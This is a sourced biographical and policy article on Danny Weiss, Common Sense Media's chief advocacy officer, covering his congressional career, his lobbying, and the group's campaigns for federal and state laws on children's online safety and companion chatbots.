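# Danny Weiss: from congressional chief of staff to chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media

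## Career before the chief advocacy post, 1988 to 2021

Daniel "Danny" Weiss is an American lobbyist and former congressional aide. He worked in the US House of Representatives for nearly 28 years, most of them for George Miller, a California Democrat, and the last 18 months for Nancy Pelosi, who led the House Democrats. He later became chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, a San Francisco nonprofit that rates media for families, supplies lessons to schools and lobbies for laws on children and technology.

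James Steyer, a civil rights lawyer, founded Common Sense Media in 2003 to review films, television and video games for their suitability for children. Apple TV, Comcast and Verizon carry its ratings. About 40 percent of its funding comes from foundations, including the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and the rest comes from individual donors and media partners' fees. This breakdown comes from InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups and considers Common Sense Media left-of-center.

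Common Sense Media added artificial intelligence to its work later. It now lists a Youth AI Safety Institute next to its ratings, research and advocacy, and it has campaigned in California for limits on companion chatbots. These are AI chat programs that simulate a humanlike relationship with the user, such as that of a friend or partner.

Weiss spent most of his time in Congress as a chief of staff, the senior aide who runs a member's office and advises the member on strategy. Wikipedia's *Congressional staff* describes the chief of staff as the highest-ranking and usually the best-paid aide. In a personal office, the job centers on one lawmaker's votes, bills and district, while a party leader's chief of staff also has to consider what a couple of hundred other members want. Leadership jobs are scarce. In 2000, Congress had about 11,700 personal staff and 274 leadership staff. Weiss was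 a chief of staff in a personal office for about two decades and to a party leader for a year and a half.

### Reporter, then aide to George Miller

In the Common Sense Media interview *Meet Our Chief Advocacy Officer, Danny Weiss* (2024), Weiss said his first job after college was as a Washington correspondent for States News Service, which reworked national news for regional papers. His first assignment was to write for the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and The Morning Call in Allentown, Pennsylvania. He gave no dates, but the job presumably ended by 1988, when he went to work for Miller.

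Miller had won a House seat in 1974 and kept it for 40 years. According to the Congressional Record (2014), he chaired the Select Committee on Children, Youth and Families, the Natural Resources Committee, and the Committee on Education and the Workforce. (Democrats call the education committee Education and Labor when they hold the majority.) Miller founded the children's committee and chaired it for ten years. According to a profile in Education Week (2006), he chaired the resources committee from 1992 to 1994 and then served as its senior Democrat until 1999. He became the senior Democrat on the education committee in 2001 and chaired it from 2007 to 2010. In 2003, the year Pelosi became Democratic leader, he also began running the House Democratic Policy Committee, a leadership post. By the time Pelosi hired Weiss, she had served in the leadership with Miller, Weiss's former boss, for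 more than a decade.

In *Tribute to Danny Weiss*, a farewell speech on the House floor, Pelosi (2019) said that Weiss had worked for all three committees. Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat who spoke after her, recalled that Weiss arrived a year after him and worked for what was then the Interior Committee, later Natural Resources. Weiss was Miller's communications director before becoming his chief of staff.

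Sources differ slightly on how long Weiss was chief of staff. Common Sense Media (2015) said 20 years when it announced that it had hired him, while Nancy Pelosi's office said 21 in *Pelosi Announces Departure of Chief of Staff Nadeam Elshami* (2017). The difference is probably due to rounding. Common Sense Media said Weiss left Congress in December 2014, and Pelosi's office said he worked for Miller until 2015, so a few weeks could account for the extra year. Both totals suggest that he became chief of staff in about 1994.

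Published payroll records don't settle the point because they start too late. LegiStorm's *Former Rep. George Miller (D-California, 11th)*, a database page of House salaries, has nothing before October 2000. It lists Weiss as "Administrative Assistant" for the last three months of that year. This need not contradict the other accounts, since administrative assistant was for decades the usual title for a member's top aide. But Miller's office paid Weiss $8,293.92 for the quarter, about a third of what it paid the legislative director, which is odd for a top aide. LegiStorm warns that its figures can mislead for aides who work for several offices at once, and a salary split between Miller's office and a committee would fit what Weiss's employers later wrote about his double role.

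### The credits from the Miller years

Weiss's later employers have linked him to some of the best-known legislation of the period. The Century Foundation, the think tank he joined in 2019, says in a biography that he was "involved in" the Affordable Care Act, the increase in the minimum wage and western water reform. Common Sense Media says he was "on the winning side" of the fights to pass the health law, save the school lunch program and protect national parks and forests. These are modest claims, since hundreds of congressional aides worked on the Affordable Care Act and the same could be said of any Democrat among them. Pelosi went further in 2017, when she said that Weiss's strategic judgment had been at the center of many of the most important measures for children and working families that Congress had passed.

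Miller's own part in these measures is easy to document:

- Western water: George Miller's office credits him with writing the Central Valley Project Improvement Act of 1992, which changed the rules for California's main federal water project.
- School meals: after Republicans won Congress in 1994, the new majority tried to scale back federally subsidized meals. Miller fought the cuts in committee and on the House floor, and Education Week dates his reputation for fiery speeches to that period.
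- The minimum wage: OnLabor's *The Retirement of George Miller*, a post on a blog about labor law, recounts how Miller and Senator Ted Kennedy in 2007 won the first increase in ten years, from $5.15 an hour to $7.25.
- The Affordable Care Act: Miller was one of three House chairmen whose committees shared responsibility for health reform. The three promised President Obama in a joint letter that they would work to pass it that year, as *House Committee Chairmen Miller, Waxman, and Rangel Pledge to Move Health Reform Forward*, from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, records.

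None of these accounts mentions Weiss. When the water act passed, he had worked for Miller for four years and was not yet chief of staff, whichever start date is correct. He was new in the job, or about to start it, when the school lunch fight began. By the time of the wage and health laws, he had run Miller's office for more than a decade. He very likely worked on both, though that is an inference from his title. No independent account has surfaced that describes a provision he drafted or a deal he made on any of the four.

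The floor tributes of March 2019 are the closest thing to evidence of Weiss's role. The most specific came from DeFazio, who was not his employer. He said that after Democrats took back the House in the 2006 election, they enlarged Pell grants (federal aid for low-income students), let public service workers have their loans forgiven, and limited how long borrowers in low-paid jobs had to keep paying. They covered the cost by ending subsidies to private lenders. DeFazio said Weiss was "right there working on that." Neither employer's biography of Weiss credits him with the student aid changes. The Century Foundation does credit him with work on water, but DeFazio, who had worked alongside Miller for years in what he called California's perpetual water wars, joked that this was one problem Weiss had not fixed.

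A farewell speech is weak evidence because speakers rarely use one to list an aide's mistakes, and everyone who spoke was a Democrat and an ally. Better evidence is scarce, which may reflect the job more than Weiss himself, since a chief of staff's work goes out under the member's name.

### Common Sense Media and Pelosi's office, 2015 to 2019

Miller retired at the end of 2014, and Weiss left Congress with him. On 5 February 2015 Common Sense Media announced that Weiss and Craig Cheslog would jointly direct its advocacy. Weiss became vice president for national policy, based in Washington, and Cheslog became vice president for California policy, based in San Francisco. Cheslog came from the staff of Tom Torlakson, the state's superintendent of public instruction, who like Miller had represented Contra Costa County. Steyer welcomed the two men by praising their former bosses as giants in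 education and saying he was pleased to have two of their top staff. He seems to have hired them for their connections as well as their experience.

The job lasted a little over two and a half years. On 7 September 2017 Pelosi, then House minority leader, named Weiss to replace Nadeam Elshami, her chief of staff for more than four years, in the third week of that month. Leadership Connect, a directory of people in government, lists Weiss as starting with Pelosi in January 2017, which is almost certainly a mistake. Pelosi's September announcement described him as the current head of Common Sense Media's Washington office, and The Hill's *Pelosi's chief of staff stepping down* also reported that he still worked there when Elshami's departure became known.

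Weiss arrived about 14 months before the November 2018 midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of the House. He stayed on when Pelosi became Speaker in January 2019. On 8 March, she announced that he was leaving. His successor, Terri McCullough, was to start on 25 March.

Weiss has received more credit for this period than for his years with Miller, but that credit is also more open to doubt. Nancy Pelosi's statement on his exit, *Pelosi Announces Departure of Chief of Staff Daniel Weiss* (2019), called his efforts vital to the unity of House Democrats as they drew up their "For the People" agenda and won the midterms. The agenda was a campaign platform whose main promises were to lower health costs, invest in infrastructure and attack corruption in Washington. The Century Foundation called Weiss's work "instrumental" to both the agenda and the victory.

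In March 2019, Cheri Bustos of Illinois, who had co-chaired the House Democrats' policy and communications committee, gave the House a first-hand account of Weiss's work on the agenda. She said that during the previous Congress he had helped members develop the platform and then tried his hardest to keep them on message, which she described as just as difficult. That is a believable picture of what a leader's chief of staff does before an election. His role in the 2018 victory is harder to establish. The president's party usually loses House seats at a midterm, whoever runs the opposition leader's office, and neither Pelosi nor the Century Foundation tried to separate Weiss's contribution from everything else that happened that year. Pelosi's tribute was also imprecise in placing Weiss "at the helm" of Common Sense Media, which Steyer ran.

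Pelosi also thanked him for managing her office's move from minority leader to Speaker. Roll Call's *For Nancy Pelosi, a woman is chief*, a profile of McCullough, offers some support for this. It mentions only briefly that Weiss had seen Pelosi through the transition and doesn't describe what he did, but its reporters had no reason to flatter him.

### The Century Foundation and the lobbying contract

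Weiss joined The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank whose board included Miller, as a senior fellow on 15 April 2019, three weeks after McCullough was due to take over. The foundation said in *Capitol Hill Veteran Danny Weiss Joins TCF as Senior Fellow* that he would work on policy for children and families and on the link between environmental problems and jobs. Its president, Mark Zuckerman, praised Weiss's network in Congress and his knowledge of how bills pass. At some point Weiss also became director of the foundation's government affairs program.

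By the autumn he was a registered lobbyist as well, with his former employer, Common Sense Media, as the client. Federal law requires people paid to lobby Congress to register and to report each quarter what they earned and which subjects they raised. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Registration* (2019) for Weiss took effect on 15 August 2019, and he signed it on 7 October. He registered as a self-employed "strategic consultant," so he was working for Common Sense Media as an outside contractor and had not yet rejoined its staff. Under recent senior government posts, he listed his work for Speaker Pelosi, which had ended about five months before the registration took effect.

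The news organization ProPublica, which republishes these filings, lists six quarterly payments that add up to $147,500.

| Quarter | Reported payment | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2019 | $15,000 | Research on children and digital media; youth vaping; children's online privacy; Section 230 |
| October to December 2019 | $25,000 | The same, with telecommunications privacy |
| January to March 2020 | $10,000 | The same, with emergency broadband |
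| April to June 2020 | $35,000 | Vaping drops out; broadband for pupils learning at home comes in |
| July to September 2020 | $27,500 | Research; online privacy and safety; Section 230; student broadband |
| October to December 2020 | $35,000 | Online privacy and safety; Section 230; student broadband |

The research item was a pair of bills called the Children and Media Research Advancement Act, which would have authorized the National Institutes of Health to run a long-term study of how digital media affect children's thinking, social and emotional development, and physical health. Weiss later said that a 2022 law led to such a program. The privacy work concerned updates to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which governs the online collection of young children's data. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most lawsuits over what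 their users post. On vaping, Weiss wanted Congress and the administration to keep flavored e-cigarettes away from young people, and he reported contacting the Food and Drug Administration and both houses of Congress.

Emergency broadband first appears in the report for early 2020, and by the summer Weiss was lobbying on the pandemic relief packages, asking for internet service for children whose schools had closed. None of the six reports mentions artificial intelligence. ProPublica cautions that filers may round their dollar totals and that some include work other than federal lobbying.

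The contract probably overlapped with the fellowship, though no dated record proves it. The Century Foundation's biography describes Weiss's time there in the past tense and gives no end date. Without an overlap, he would have had to join the foundation in April, take on the government affairs program and leave by mid-August. The biography does not mention the lobbying, and the only work for Common Sense Media it describes is what he did between his two jobs in Congress.

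The end date of the contract is also slightly unclear. ProPublica records that Weiss terminated the engagement on 15 February 2021, but it dates the work itself from 15 August 2019 to 31 October 2020. The work probably stopped in October and the paperwork followed in February. Common Sense Media's own filings support this. The group registered to lobby with its own staff, on much the same subjects plus general support for public schools, and ProPublica names Weiss as its only lobbyist. That list gives quarters without years, but counting back from early 2024 puts the first report in the last quarter of 2020. Weiss reported $35,000 from the outside contract for that quarter, as much as in any other, which is a lot for October alone. Still, he had most likely moved from contractor to staff by the end of 2020. InfluenceWatch says that he has worked for Common Sense Media since 2015, but this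 leaves out his year and a half with Pelosi and the months at the Century Foundation before the contract began.

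## The chief advocacy job and the case for national and state laws

Weiss probably became chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media in 2021 or 2022, some time after he rejoined its staff, but no announcement of his return or the appointment has surfaced. The best evidence for the date is tax data on Give Freely, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, which lists him under that title in figures labelled 2022. InfluenceWatch also gives him the title, citing the group's staff page as it stood in April 2023. He may have held another title first. Civic Intelligence's *Danny Weiss*, a page that groups tax returns by officers' names, includes a "VP Policy," though it carries a warning that it can merge people who share a name.

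Weiss probably still holds the job in December 2026, though this is harder to confirm. The last dated statement under his name and title is from 4 March 2026, and no report of a departure has surfaced since.

As chief advocacy officer, Weiss runs Common Sense Media's work with governments, and InfluenceWatch calls him the organization's chief lobbyist. In an August 2024 interview with Common Sense Media, he said his team talks regularly to lawmakers, journalists and business leaders and spends a lot of time suggesting technical changes to bills. He described the job as translating complicated policy into plain words for parents, and parents' worries into a form lawmakers can act on. The work covers privacy, social media, AI and affordable broadband. Common Sense Media's list of its public filings includes comments to regulators in Britain, Australia and the European Union, and letters on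 bills in more than a dozen U.S. states.

Weiss shares this work with several prominent colleagues. Steyer usually speaks for the group, and Amina Fazlullah handles technology policy. Bruce Reed, a former deputy chief of staff in the Biden White House, became head of AI in March 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025). Reed also leads the Youth AI Safety Institute, which opened in May 2026 to test and rate AI products on a budget of $20 million a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026). Since 2017, the witnesses and authors named in the filings list have included Steyer, Fazlullah and several others, but never Weiss. That would fit a manager who sends others to testify, but it makes his own contribution hard to isolate.

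### What Weiss argued in August 2024

The interview is Weiss's fullest account of his own views. He said social media companies claim to be doing a great job and leave it to parents to protect their children. Weiss agreed that parents matter most in a child's life, but he called this unfair to them because companies are much better at keeping children online than parents are at limiting their time, and many children know how to get around parental controls. He wanted lawmakers to make the companies change their products.

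Some of the group's research supports the first half of this. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), a report that Weiss co-wrote, cites a 2023 study in which 68 percent of children under 13 said they used teen-rated apps and social media. Age ratings and household rules evidently often fail. This doesn't show that laws will do better, and some new laws also depend on parents. A California act of October 2025, which Google and Meta supported, requires app stores and operating systems to tell apps a child's age, but they rely on the age the parent declares.

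Weiss also said companies would never make the necessary changes on their own, because they earn so much from keeping children hooked. He had made the same point two weeks earlier in Common Sense Media's *Statement on The White House Kids Online Health & Safety Task Force* (2024). The best evidence comes from Britain, where a children's design code took effect in September 2021 and, according to Fazlullah and colleagues, led to nearly 100 changes to platforms. They also cite internal documents, unsealed in lawsuits, in which people at Meta used phrases such as "digital cocaine" about its products, though lawyers suing a company naturally pick its most damaging documents. Weiss's claim is difficult to disprove, because large platforms have faced the threat of regulation for years and he could attribute any voluntary improvement to that threat. OpenAI's agreement with Common Sense Media on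 chatbot rules in California fits his view, since it came after the two had filed rival ballot initiatives.

Weiss wanted lawmakers to set limits on AI before everyone was using it, which he thought they had failed to do with social media. States have moved faster this time. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Fazlullah and colleagues count about 100 AI measures that 38 states passed in 2025 alone, although these include rules on election deepfakes and hiring that have little to do with children. Teenagers took up AI even faster than states regulated it. By 2025, according to the group's research, 72 percent had tried an AI companion and half used one regularly. *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI* (Luscombe, 2026), a TIME report on a summit the group held in October 2026, shows that the comparison with social media is still in use.

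The comparison depends on how strong the case against social media is. Researchers still dispute how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health social media caused, and much of the evidence is correlational. Weiss was fairly careful, speaking of a national conversation about the role of social media and calling for more research. But he also said enough was already known for lawmakers to act.

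Finally, Weiss said that bills move a little more easily in the states than in Congress, which he called "a slog" but said the group never loses sight of. He cited privacy and online safety laws that the group had helped to pass that year in Maryland, Colorado and New York. He also said "we" had led the fight for California's consumer privacy law, but that was in 2018, when Weiss was working for Pelosi and Reed was negotiating for the group.

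### One federal success and two stalled bills

The clearest link between Weiss's lobbying and a federal law is the Children and Media Research Advancement Act, the research bill he had lobbied for as a contractor from 2019. The campaign continued after he joined the staff. In 2022 the group's filings included an April letter from researchers, a June letter to Senate leaders and an October letter in which a coalition asked the Senate health committee to put the bill into a mental health package. Congress passed it that December as part of a large spending law. The resulting program is at the National Institute of Mental Health. Weiss had worked on the bill for about three years, longer than on most things he is credited with. A coalition of other people had worked on it for about as long, and no account separates his share from theirs.

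Research money has few enemies. The group has had a much harder time with the two bills that would regulate companies:

- The update to COPPA, usually called COPPA 2.0, would extend the 1998 law's privacy protections from young children to teenagers and ban advertising targeted at them. The Federal Trade Commission has revised its rules under the old law, but only Congress can raise the age limit.
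- The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind.

Both bills cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on 27 July 2023. *Statement on Senate Passage of Bipartisan Bills to Protect Kids’ Safety Online* (2023), the group's press release, was a little premature, since the full Senate did not pass them until a year later, as one package, by 91 to 3. Weiss, whose interview appeared about a week after that vote, described this as momentum. The House never voted on the package.

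Senators reintroduced KOSA in 2025. On 3 March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its own versions, an online safety bill called the KIDS Act and a separate COPPA update. Weiss responded the next day in a statement from Common Sense Media (2026). He thanked the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, for some improvements but called the text disappointing. He wanted it to require more of companies and less of parents, and thought the Senate's 2024 package was better. No available record shows KOSA or COPPA 2.0 becoming law by December 2026.

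Lobbying by technology companies, which Weiss blames for delays, only partly explains them. Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union also oppose KOSA. They expect platforms to protect themselves by removing lawful material about sexuality or mental health, including material that some teenagers badly need. Supporters reply that KOSA regulates design features, not posts. But a platform that must reduce harm from its recommendations has to decide which posts are harmful to recommend, so design and content are harder to separate than supporters suggest.

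Weiss said in 2024 that the group had been trying to update COPPA for more than ten years. Judged by results alone, the effort has gone poorly. The better argument for continuing is that a federal law would cover children in states whose legislatures never act.

### New York and the other states

New York best illustrates Weiss's point about the states. In 2024 it passed two laws that he called groundbreaking. The Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act restricts the algorithmic feeds that platforms can show to minors, and the Child Data Protection Act limits what online services can do with minors' data. In 2025 the state added warning labels for social media, under a law that Common Sense Media sponsored and helped draft. It also began requiring companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to direct anyone in crisis to sources of help.

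States pass bills faster than Congress does, but rulemaking and lawsuits can then delay the laws. The SAFE for Kids Act could not take effect until the state's attorney general had written rules for it, including rules on age assurance (estimating or verifying a user's age). Common Sense Media was still sending comments on those rules in December 2025, 18 months after the legislature passed the act. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged Maryland's children's design code in court, and Fazlullah and colleagues say the litigation has kept the code from taking effect.

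The group's next big effort in New York was a stricter chatbot bill, S.9051. It would require age verification and bar companies from offering minors chatbots with unsafe features that simulate relationships. Its enforcement provisions are unusually tough. A company could have to destroy data and hand over profits, and it could not use contract terms to force families into private arbitration. If a user came to harm, the law would presume that the chatbot had caused it unless the company proved otherwise. This presumption would greatly help grieving families, because the company holds most of the evidence. Companies have more reason to fight it than any other provision, since suicide and self-harm rarely have a single cause.

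Attorney General Letitia James supported the bill. In May 2026 the group sent lawmakers a memo of support with 23 other organizations and more than 300 mental health practitioners, and the legislature passed the bill in June. No record has surfaced of Governor Kathy Hochul signing or vetoing it, possibly because New York's legislature often sends bills to the governor months after passing them, sometimes as late as December.

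Elsewhere, Vermont and Nebraska have passed design codes with the group's support, and Virginia and Michigan took up chatbot bills in 2026. In September 2026, California became the first state to ban addictive social media features for users under 16, according to Common Sense Media.

### The fight over preemption

All of this depends on Congress allowing states to set their own rules. If a federal law overrode state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption, Weiss's team would lose its most successful approach, advocating for state laws.

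In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. Common Sense Media opposed it in a series of letters, one of them signed with more than 100 other organizations, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt that autumn, through the annual defense bill, drew another coalition letter. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

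An executive order can't repeal a state law. Fazlullah and colleagues think the threat to cut broadband funding is also weak, because the law that created the funding does not mention AI, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress gave an agency power over something states normally regulate without saying so. The order also called for a single national framework to be proposed to Congress, and the White House issued its proposals in March 2026. The order exempted state child-safety laws from the proposed congressional override, but did not give them the same exemption from lawsuits or funding cuts.

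The dispute was still going in May 2026, when the group wrote to Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to oppose a federal "ceiling," which would stop states from going further than the national rule. A federal floor would set a minimum and let states add to it. Congress is not known to have enacted a ceiling on state AI laws since then.

The case for one national standard is stronger than the 99–1 vote suggests. A chatbot is the same product in Ohio and New York. If each state defines a companion chatbot differently, sets its own age limit and requires its own audit, a large company can hire lawyers to keep track, but a start-up may have to give up or follow the strictest state everywhere. When a company follows the strictest state everywhere, legislators in Albany or Sacramento are in effect making rules for people who never voted for them. Regulating trade between states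 is Congress's job. A single rule would also protect children in states that have done nothing, and give companies one method of age assurance to build and secure instead of a dozen.

The group replies that Congress keeps proposing to remove state protections without offering federal ones. This is a strong argument against the 2025 ban, which would have left a decade-long gap. Fazlullah and colleagues add that Congress has considered updating COPPA for more than 15 years without doing so, and that states have had to act instead, beginning with California in 2018. By their count, Congress had passed one AI law by the end of 2025, which dealt only with deepfakes.

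The reply works less well against a federal bill with serious protections, which would give children a national standard and leave only the question of whether states could exceed it. Weiss says they should be able to, and in a March 2026 statement he praised the Senate's package for protecting states' right to make and enforce their own laws. A good practical reason for this position is that Congress, as COPPA's history shows, takes so long to revise laws that a ceiling set in 2026 might still be in place in 2050. Common Sense Media also has an institutional interest in state legislation, since it keeps model bills that it can adapt for any state and supported legislation in eight of them in 2025. A federal minimum that states could exceed would address the worry about unprotected children but not the complaint about 50 sets of rules, and neither side has found a way to resolve both.

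### The 2026 report and the First Amendment

*Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* sets out the group's legal strategy at length. Weiss co-wrote it with Fazlullah, Holly Grosshans, Ariel Fox Johnson, Brenna Leasor and Nathan Barber, and the report does not credit sections individually. The Oak Foundation paid for it.

It mainly argues that lawmakers should regulate how products work rather than what people say on them. It calls for limits on endless feeds, autoplay and repeated notifications because such laws have the best chance of surviving in court. Companies usually challenge children's safety laws by arguing that they violate the First Amendment, are too vague, or conflict with Section 230, the federal law that shields companies from lawsuits over users' posts. Several courts have now held that Section 230 does not cover a company's own design choices.

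The First Amendment is the harder obstacle. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available, and most laws fail this test. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass, since the state needs only an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify users' ages, and upheld it 6 to 3. Fazlullah and colleagues expect the decision to affect other laws unevenly.

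| Type of law | Likely treatment after *Paxton* |
|---|---|
| Age checks for pornography | On fairly solid ground |
| Bans on social media for minors | Probably still strict scrutiny |
| Design codes and limits on feeds | Possibly intermediate scrutiny |
| Age checks in app stores | Depends on whether courts see apps as speech or as purchases |
| Bans on AI companions for minors | The most uncertain |

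They conclude that *Paxton* should be helpful or neutral for most children's safety laws, but their own evidence is less encouraging. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas blocked a law requiring age checks for almost all app downloads. The judge found that it failed both tests, partly because Texas already had the law upheld in *Paxton* to keep children away from pornography. By that reasoning, upholding one kind of age check makes the next kind harder to justify.

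The design argument also has a weak point. Fazlullah and colleagues cite a California ruling that a state may restrict feeds driven only by a user's past activity, because such feeds do not express anything. They also welcome *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which an appeals court allowed a lawsuit over TikTok's recommendations. The court considered the recommendations TikTok's own expression and therefore outside Section 230. Both rulings help the group's side, but their reasoning is in tension over whether recommendations are speech. If recommendations are a company's speech, Section 230 may not protect them, but the First Amendment might. Fazlullah and colleagues acknowledge that courts will have to decide how much protection such speech deserves.

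There is even less precedent for chatbots. The main case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge let it proceed. The report describes this decision in one place as a ruling that chatbot output is not necessarily protected speech, and in another as a refusal to decide the question. The second, narrower reading is safer. The companies settled in January 2026, so the case will not resolve the question, but a law like New York's S.9051 could end up testing it.

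Fazlullah and colleagues want Congress to pass the Senate version of KOSA and update COPPA, and they want a ban on training AI models on children's personal information. They recommend that states restrict unsafe chatbot features, require privacy-protecting age checks on platforms with harmful designs, and put warning labels on social media. They also ask for affordable broadband and lessons in using AI, both older causes of the group. For enforcement, they favor properly funded regulators, attorneys general who can impose fines, and private lawsuits.

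Their most ambitious proposal is to require safety assessments of high-risk AI products before children can use them. Carmakers and drug companies already follow similar rules, and requiring these assessments would be the most direct way to avoid repeating what happened with social media. But they don't specify who would carry out the assessments or what a chatbot would have to do to pass.

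## California: limits on chatbots, the 2025 veto and the agreement with OpenAI

Common Sense Media first tried to get a strict chatbot law passed in its home state, but failed. In 2025 it sponsored Assembly Bill 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes and campaigns for it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, authored AB 1064.

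The bill was originally much broader than a chatbot law. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*, the first version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, along with social scoring (ranking people by their behavior) and some facial recognition. It would also have required developers to classify their systems by how much they could harm children, and to get a parent's written consent before training a model on a child's personal information.

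Amendments then confined the bill to companion chatbots. In *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*, Common Sense Media presented this as an improvement, saying that the changes cut the bill's cost and limited it to the most urgent and harmful uses. CalMatters (2025) reported that the final version barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming them. The harms included encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and having sexually explicit conversations with a child.

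The main problem was the word "capable". Chatbots generate replies from statistical patterns, and Fazlullah and colleagues, including Weiss, say in a report that neither developers nor users can predict those replies with certainty. A cautious company could not have promised that its chatbot would never give a child a harmful answer, so it might well have barred minors from using it.

### The veto and Weiss's response

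Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they could lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

The industry had made similar complaints. StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* reports that an executive at TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, wrote an open letter in July arguing that the bill defined companion chatbots too broadly. It also reports that the letter objected to the cost of annual reports, but the article confuses AB 1064 with SB 243, another chatbot bill, which did require them. Other critics told Axios that AB 1064 would have required chatbots to be factually accurate, leaving companies and regulators to decide what was true. This is partly a free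 speech objection, since the First Amendment protects many false statements.

Common Sense Media blamed lobbying for the veto. Its *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), which carried a statement from Steyer, described a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." Before the veto, Bauer-Kahan had complained in Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that no opponent had ever before hired extra lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. The lobbying was evidently heavy, but Newsom's objection could still be right.

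Weiss's two interviews that week are the clearest record of his own part in the California campaign. He told StateScoop that the bill could have saved children's lives. He was fairly gentle with Newsom, saying the group understood that the governor was under "tremendous pressure from the tech lobby" and had many technology bills to consider. He also defended the bill's central rule, saying it was "extremely reasonable" to bar companies from distributing AI companions to children if the companions promoted self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activities.

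The bill would have banned any chatbot that might foreseeably promote self-harm, which could have covered nearly every chatbot on the market. Weiss described a narrower ban on chatbots that do promote self-harm, which sounds reasonable. He came closer to acknowledging the bill's breadth when he told Axios that the group needed to understand the governor's concerns better because "the truth is, the bill placed very strict limits."

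Supporters could make a stronger reply by accepting that some products would disappear. Fazlullah and colleagues argue that companies should not offer these chatbots to children until they can reliably prevent harmful and manipulative behavior. Newsom thought minors would lose too much, because they also use chatbots to learn. Bauer-Kahan maintained that her bill would not have affected educational tools.

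### The weaker bill that became law

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots more lightly than the vetoed bill would have. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in crisis to help. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

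Common Sense Media endorsed this bill on 3 February, the day Padilla introduced it, with a statement from Amina Fazlullah (Common Sense Media, 2025). The group still backed the bill later in the session, when it announced that a committee had approved it. But after amendments weakened the bill, the group withdrew its support and put its effort into AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. Among other changes, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits after companies objected.

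Weiss told StateScoop that SB 243 "doesn't prevent" chatbots from promoting the harms he had listed. He was right about eating disorders and illegal activities, which the law leaves out. He was less fair about self-harm, because the law bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing self-harm content. Having a protocol is still much easier than meeting AB 1064's test.

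Other advocates pointed out that the protections for minors apply only when a company has "actual knowledge" of a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The protections may cover more minors starting in 2027, when California's app store act will require developers to treat the age a parent has declared as the main evidence of a user's age.

### The agreement with OpenAI

After the veto, the group said it would revise the bill and try to pass it quickly in 2026. That autumn, it also prepared to bypass the legislature by filing a ballot initiative, a proposed law that goes to California voters if enough of them sign a petition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed a rival initiative that winter.

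On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their two ballot measures into the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act. The agreement was a surprise because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the group's bill only months earlier, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* noted. OpenAI reportedly committed at least $10 million to the campaign.

The merged measure kept a good deal:

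- Companies would have had to use age assurance and offer parental controls.
- They could not have let chatbots manipulate children through emotional dependency or simulated romance.
- They could not have aimed advertising at children, and would have faced stricter privacy rules.
- They would have had to assess their products' risks and submit to audits.

It covered only conversational AI, so it left out the other systems in the original AB 1064. It also dropped the private right of action, which would have let harmed families sue companies.

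Critics said that the measure would shield the companies it was supposed to regulate. Children Now, a California advocacy group, wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. In March 2026, a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups published an open letter, "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California," attacking both the text and the way it came about. Common Sense Media says that it wrote the merged measure itself. Even so, OpenAI could have had a lot of influence without writing the text, because it could have withheld its money and its agreement if it disliked it.

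Using a ballot initiative was also a problem. California's legislature generally can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it, so a loophole might have lasted for years. Because AI changes so quickly, this is a good reason to prefer an ordinary bill.

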